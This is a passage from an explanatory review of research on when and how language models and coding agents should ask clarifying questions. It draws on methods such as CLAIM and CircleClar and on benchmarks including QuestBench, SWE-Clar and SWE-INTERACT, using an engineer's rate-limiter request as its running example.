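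The five answers come from five different models, because a single model tends to repeat the same interpretation. In a test set where 88% of requests needed clarification, sampling one model repeatedly flagged only 34% of all requests, while using five models flagged 73%. In another set, where half the requests needed clarification, one model flagged 31% and five models flagged 61%, which was too many.

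Repeated sampling could therefore miss a model's learned habit of answering such messages with code. The model may write code in all ten samples, so the entropy would be zero and the engineer would get a class with no warning. Even a six-to-four split only describes what models tend to write, which may differ from what engineers who send that message tend to want.

Disagreement is also an unreliable sign on its own. Five models may suggest five different gifts when any would do, or give the same answer to a request that leaves out something essential. CLAIM therefore has another model judge whether the request is complete. If the two signals conflict, as they did on 52% of the requests used for training, a further model decides between them.

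#### Checking each reading

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, test each reading before counting it. One of their examples is a question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A clarification is a rewritten question that names the film. Write *x* for the original question, *W*(*x*) for its set of valid answers, *c* for a clarification and *y_c* for the answer to it. Tang and colleagues set three conditions:

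- *Uniqueness*: the clarification has exactly one answer, so *P*(*y_c* | *c*) = 1.
- *Faithfulness*: that answer is also valid for the original question, so *y_c* ∈ *W*(*x*).
- *Answer equivalence*: two clarifications count as the same if and only if they have the same answer, *y_c* = *y_c′*.

Under these conditions, each valid answer matches one group of equivalent clarifications. A model should then be able to go from an answer to a clarification and back again. Their method, CircleClar, has the model list all plausible answers to a question, several times over. For each answer *y*, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question *R* times. The method calculates

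*q* = (number of times the model returns to *y*) / *R*

and keeps *y* if it is the most common answer and *q* reaches a set threshold. If no answers survive, the model should decline to answer. If one survives, it should give that answer, and if two or more survive, it should ask.

CircleClar was better than the alternative methods at recovering the set of answers a model knew in seven of twelve comparisons, on factual questions and database queries. Its test of each answer mainly removes false alternatives. The test can't add a reading that the model never listed. It also doesn't account for how likely each reading is, so a reading that one engineer in a hundred intends would trigger a question as readily as one that forty intend.

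For the engineer's message, the two clarified questions might be "Can you write a rate limiter class?" and "Which approach to rate limiting should we choose?" The second doesn't meet the uniqueness condition, since even a clear request for advice has many good answers. The method could still work if it treated every comparison of designs as the same answer. But if the model also answered the second question with code, the design reading would fail the test, and under the rule the model would write the class.

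### Choosing what to ask

A model that detects an ambiguous request still has to choose which clarifying question to ask. The engineer doesn't say whether the team has settled the design, what counts as a customer, or how many requests are too many. Only the first determines whether the engineer wants code.

In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) study problems that a model can solve once it learns one missing fact. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now. The model should ask how many she started with. It chooses from a list of possible questions, so the test has a definite right answer.

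The best models chose the right question more than 90% of the time in school maths, but less than 50% of the time in logic and planning problems. A basic search program scored 99.8% on the logic problems and 93.9% on the planning ones. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. A more lasting result is that solving a problem and finding what it lacks are partly separate skills. When Li and colleagues counted only the logic problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, its score for choosing the question hardly changed.

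*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* extends the test to problems with several missing facts and to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models recognised that they needed more information but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too few about four times as often as they guessed too many. Telling them the correct number helped only slightly. They often stopped asking too early, although a poor first question did little harm if they went on to ask relevant ones. A model helping an engineer could also stop too early if it learned that the design was still open and then recommended a design without asking what the limit was for.

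CLAIM chooses between questions by estimating how much each would reduce disagreement. A model writes three candidate questions and a simulated reply to each. The five models then answer the request again with that reply included, which gives a new entropy *E*₂. The information gain is

*IG* = *E*₁ − *E*₂

where *E*₁ is the entropy before the question. In the engineer's case, *E*₁ is 0.67. If the model asks what kind of answer the engineer wants and the simulated reply is "compare the options", all ten answers should become comparisons. *E*₂ is then 0, and the gain is 0.67. A question about accounts and access keys would probably leave the split at six to four, for a gain of zero.

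This step seems to help models ask about the right thing. In one test set, a model trained on questions chosen this way asked about the correct missing detail in 55% of cases, compared with 43% for a model trained without the step. But the calculation rewards any question that makes the answers agree. If the model asked which programming language the company uses and the reply was "Python", all ten answers might be code. The gain would again be 0.67, even though the engineer wanted advice.

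### Training models to ask

Ordinary training can teach a model not to ask clarifying questions. Suppose 60 of 100 people who send the engineer's message want code and 40 want advice. A reply with code satisfies 60 of them immediately, while a question satisfies nobody immediately. Someone who rates only the first reply will therefore tend to prefer the code. To a rater who sees the whole conversation, the question looks better if it leads to the right answer for all 100 people.

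Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the later turns of a conversation and used them to train models to choose between clarifying and answering, according to Tang and colleagues. The method depends on how realistic the simulated users are. If they always reply promptly and helpfully, training will not teach a model how often questions delay real users or fail to get a useful reply.

Running CLAIM's procedure for every user would be slow, since a single request can require 25 model calls, so Yang and colleagues used it to produce training data instead. They generated about 10,000 examples in advance and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to make the decision by itself. The model first learned to imitate the examples. It then wrote four replies to each request, and training made the replies that scored above the average of the four more likely.

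The table shows how often the model correctly decided whether to ask. The second column gives the score of a model that always asks, which equals the share of requests that need clarification.

| Test set | Always asking | Before training | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test (synthetic requests) | 61.9% | 61.4% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| IN3 (vague tasks for an agent) | 88.0% | 78.7% | 85.2% | 87.0% |
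| CLAMBER (questions on many subjects) | 50.0% | 54.9% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

Training helped on all three sets, with most of the improvement coming from the first stage. But on IN3 the trained model did no better than one that asked every time, and on CLAMBER it was still wrong about a third of the time. The second stage scored replies by whether they matched the procedure's decisions, not by how the conversation turned out, so it couldn't correct the procedure's mistakes.

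A model can also learn to ask for clarification too often if every training example is missing information. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains four small models on equal numbers of complete and incomplete maths problems, so the training includes cases where the model should answer directly. To teach the difference between design and implementation questions, developers would need similar data, such as messages like the engineer's from people who had recorded which kind of answer they wanted.

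### Finding out what to build, then building it

Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether coding agents can learn what a user wants and then build it correctly. The user wants working software in all three, so the benchmarks don't test how agents choose between giving advice and writing code.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had each paid at least $4,000. It leaves out design-oriented jobs that were hard to grade objectively. The agent gets an incomplete request, can ask a simulated client any number of questions, then builds the software without further contact. It succeeds only if the software passes every test. Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%. GLM-5.3 Flash had the lowest at 39%.

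To measure how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues tested the two cheapest models under other conditions:

| Information from the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first request | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions before or during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

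Asking before coding closed more than half of the gap between an incomplete request and full requirements. The agents tended to stop asking too soon and could have closed more of it. By the end of a typical conversation, they had full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the first request, depending on the model. They had instructions to clarify important details, so their scores don't measure how they would do without that instruction.

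Both models did worse when they could keep asking while they coded, which is surprising because agents in HiL-Bench needed to explore a task to discover what was missing. But the agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the client's files before asking, so they didn't have to write code to find the gaps. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that switch between asking and coding confuse their old assumptions with the client's current requirements. This would fit the earlier evidence that models hold on to their first guesses, but it is untested, and stronger models may cope better.

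*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more demanding user, who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals requirements over several messages. It uses 75 tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. The two strongest models succeeded roughly half as often as they did with full instructions at the start, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 50.7% to 26.7% and GPT-5.5 from 48.0% to 24.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%.

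Scores dropped only partly because the user revealed the requirements slowly. When a more forthcoming user gave the requirements on request, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29.3% of tasks, still far below their scores with full instructions.

Misreading the user explains only some failed attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure. Misunderstood requirements and bad assumptions made up about 14% of the labels, while bugs and forgotten requirements made up roughly a third each. Another 12% were flaws in the test, where the simulated user never mentioned something the agent needed. By the end of a session, GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models had addressed more than 90% of the user's goals on average, so they usually knew what the user wanted but made mistakes in building it.

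An agent's instructions can also affect whether it finds out what the user wants. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) gave four models 500 software problems, each introduced by a short message that left out key details. The models solved an average of 32.9% with an off-the-shelf agent and 44.1% with an agent instructed to interact with the user. King and Flanigan's own agent lists the details it needs, such as the expected behaviour, marks the missing ones "unknown" and asks the user to fill them in. With this agent, the models averaged 46.9%, although one of the four did better with the simpler instructions.

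Asking more questions didn't always help. For one problem with a very simple fix, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the simulated user answered only two. One of the unanswered questions was how the program should treat invalid inputs. GPT-5 didn't ask again and wrote code that ignored invalid inputs, but the user wanted an error. GPT-5 mini asked just two questions about the same problem, and both were useful.

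### Showing the reading before doing the work

A model can also show how it interpreted a request without asking an open question, most simply by restating the task. It could tell the engineer, "You want to choose an approach to limiting requests, and you don't need code yet." An engineer who wanted the class would see the mistake at once.

*SWE-Clar* provides some evidence that restatements expose misreadings. After each agent had finished asking questions, a separate run with the same information described what the client wanted. The software met 86% to 91% of the requirements that were described correctly, depending on the model, but only 34% to 68% of those described incorrectly. A client who read the incorrect descriptions could have corrected them before coding began, although nobody tested this. Restating would not have caught every failure, since 6% to 8% of all requirements had a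 correct description but faulty code.

A specific restatement can get more out of a user than a general question, because even a mistaken one gives the user something to correct. In one of King and Flanigan's examples, a user wants a function to accept either nothing or a set (a collection without duplicates). Two agents asked what types it should accept. One also proposed converting any other collection into a set, and the user replied that the function should raise an error instead. The other agent never received this correction and got the behaviour wrong.

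#### Stating an assumption

After restating a task, a model can wait for confirmation or state its assumption and continue, as in "I've assumed that you haven't chosen a design, so this compares three. If you have, tell me which and I'll write the code." This takes the engineer almost no time in a chat, but an agent may mention the assumption only at the end of a long summary, after it has changed the files. The model also has to notice that it is making an assumption, which the agents in Ambig-DS often failed to do.

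#### Answering more than one reading

If the design and implementation answers are both short, the model can give both. For example, it could compare three approaches in a paragraph, then write a small class for the one it recommends. The engineer would then have a useful answer whichever question they meant.

Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at listing all the plausible answers to an ambiguous question when asked once. They compared this single request with CircleClar, scoring each list out of 100 for how well it matched the correct answers that the model knew. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-30B scored 24.5 with the single request and 46.3 with CircleClar, while GPT-5.5 scored 46.9 and 49.3. But GPT-5.5's list from the single request matched the correct set exactly for only 17% of the questions, so a reply that appears to cover every reading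 may leave one out.

The other limitation is length. Three independent decisions about a rate limiter, with two options each, produce eight possible implementations, which is more code than a user would want to read. The model would do better to compare the options in words and wait for the user to choose before writing code.

#### Agreeing on a plan

For larger jobs, the agent can write a plan and wait for approval before changing any files. Raghavendra and colleagues had agents save a plan at the start of each task, then had another model check how many of the user's goals the plan covered. Some of the strongest models covered more than 80% of the goals in their first plan, despite the vague request. Coverage usually fell in the first version of the code, partly because the grader scored plans more leniently and partly because the agents missed details when they built the software.

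Plans differed greatly in quality. For a task about importing author records into a library catalogue, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. A user who knew the catalogue well might have spotted what the second plan left out, but someone less familiar with it could easily have approved the plan, because nothing in it showed what was missing. The benefit therefore depends on who reviews the plan. In TiGanEval, where agents planned without any review, planning didn't raise the success rate.

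A plan to build something also assumes that the user wants it built. If the engineer receives five steps for adding a limiter to the gateway, they can object before any code is written, which is much better than discovering the decision in a finished class. But the plan presents only one design, so it doesn't answer the design question.

Some coding tools can block edits until the user is ready. Cursor's Ask mode did this for the developer who asked about compatibility code, but the model still misread the question and didn't give the assessment they had asked for. Such a mode also protects only people who have turned it on.

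### Saying what kind of answer is wanted

Users can avoid much of this by stating two things that the engineer left out, namely how far the work has got and what form the answer should take. The engineer could choose from messages like these:

| Stage of the work | Message |
|---|---|
| The team hasn't chosen a design | "We haven't decided how to limit requests. Compare two or three approaches and recommend one. Don't write code yet." |
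| The team has a tentative design | "We're leaning towards counting by account at the gateway. What could go wrong with that?" |
| The team has settled the design | "We've agreed to count by account at the gateway and keep one shared tally. Write the class in Python." |
| The engineer isn't sure what they need | "Heavy users are slowing the service down. Ask me what you need to know, then suggest what to do first." |

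Nobody has measured how much such wording reduces misreadings of design questions. It should help, because each message makes one kind of answer much more likely than the other. "Don't write code yet" also makes mistakes easier to notice and correct, because a broken instruction is more obvious than a wrong guess about what the engineer meant.

Stating the purpose of a request also helps. If an engineer says that the service slows down every night at midnight, the model can suggest spreading out the largest customer's requests instead of limiting everyone's.

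The engineer also has to say when the design stage is over. After reading a comparison, they might reply, "The second one looks good." An agent could take that as permission to start coding, or as a comment from someone who still wants to discuss it with the team. "Let's use the second one. Please write it now" is much clearer.
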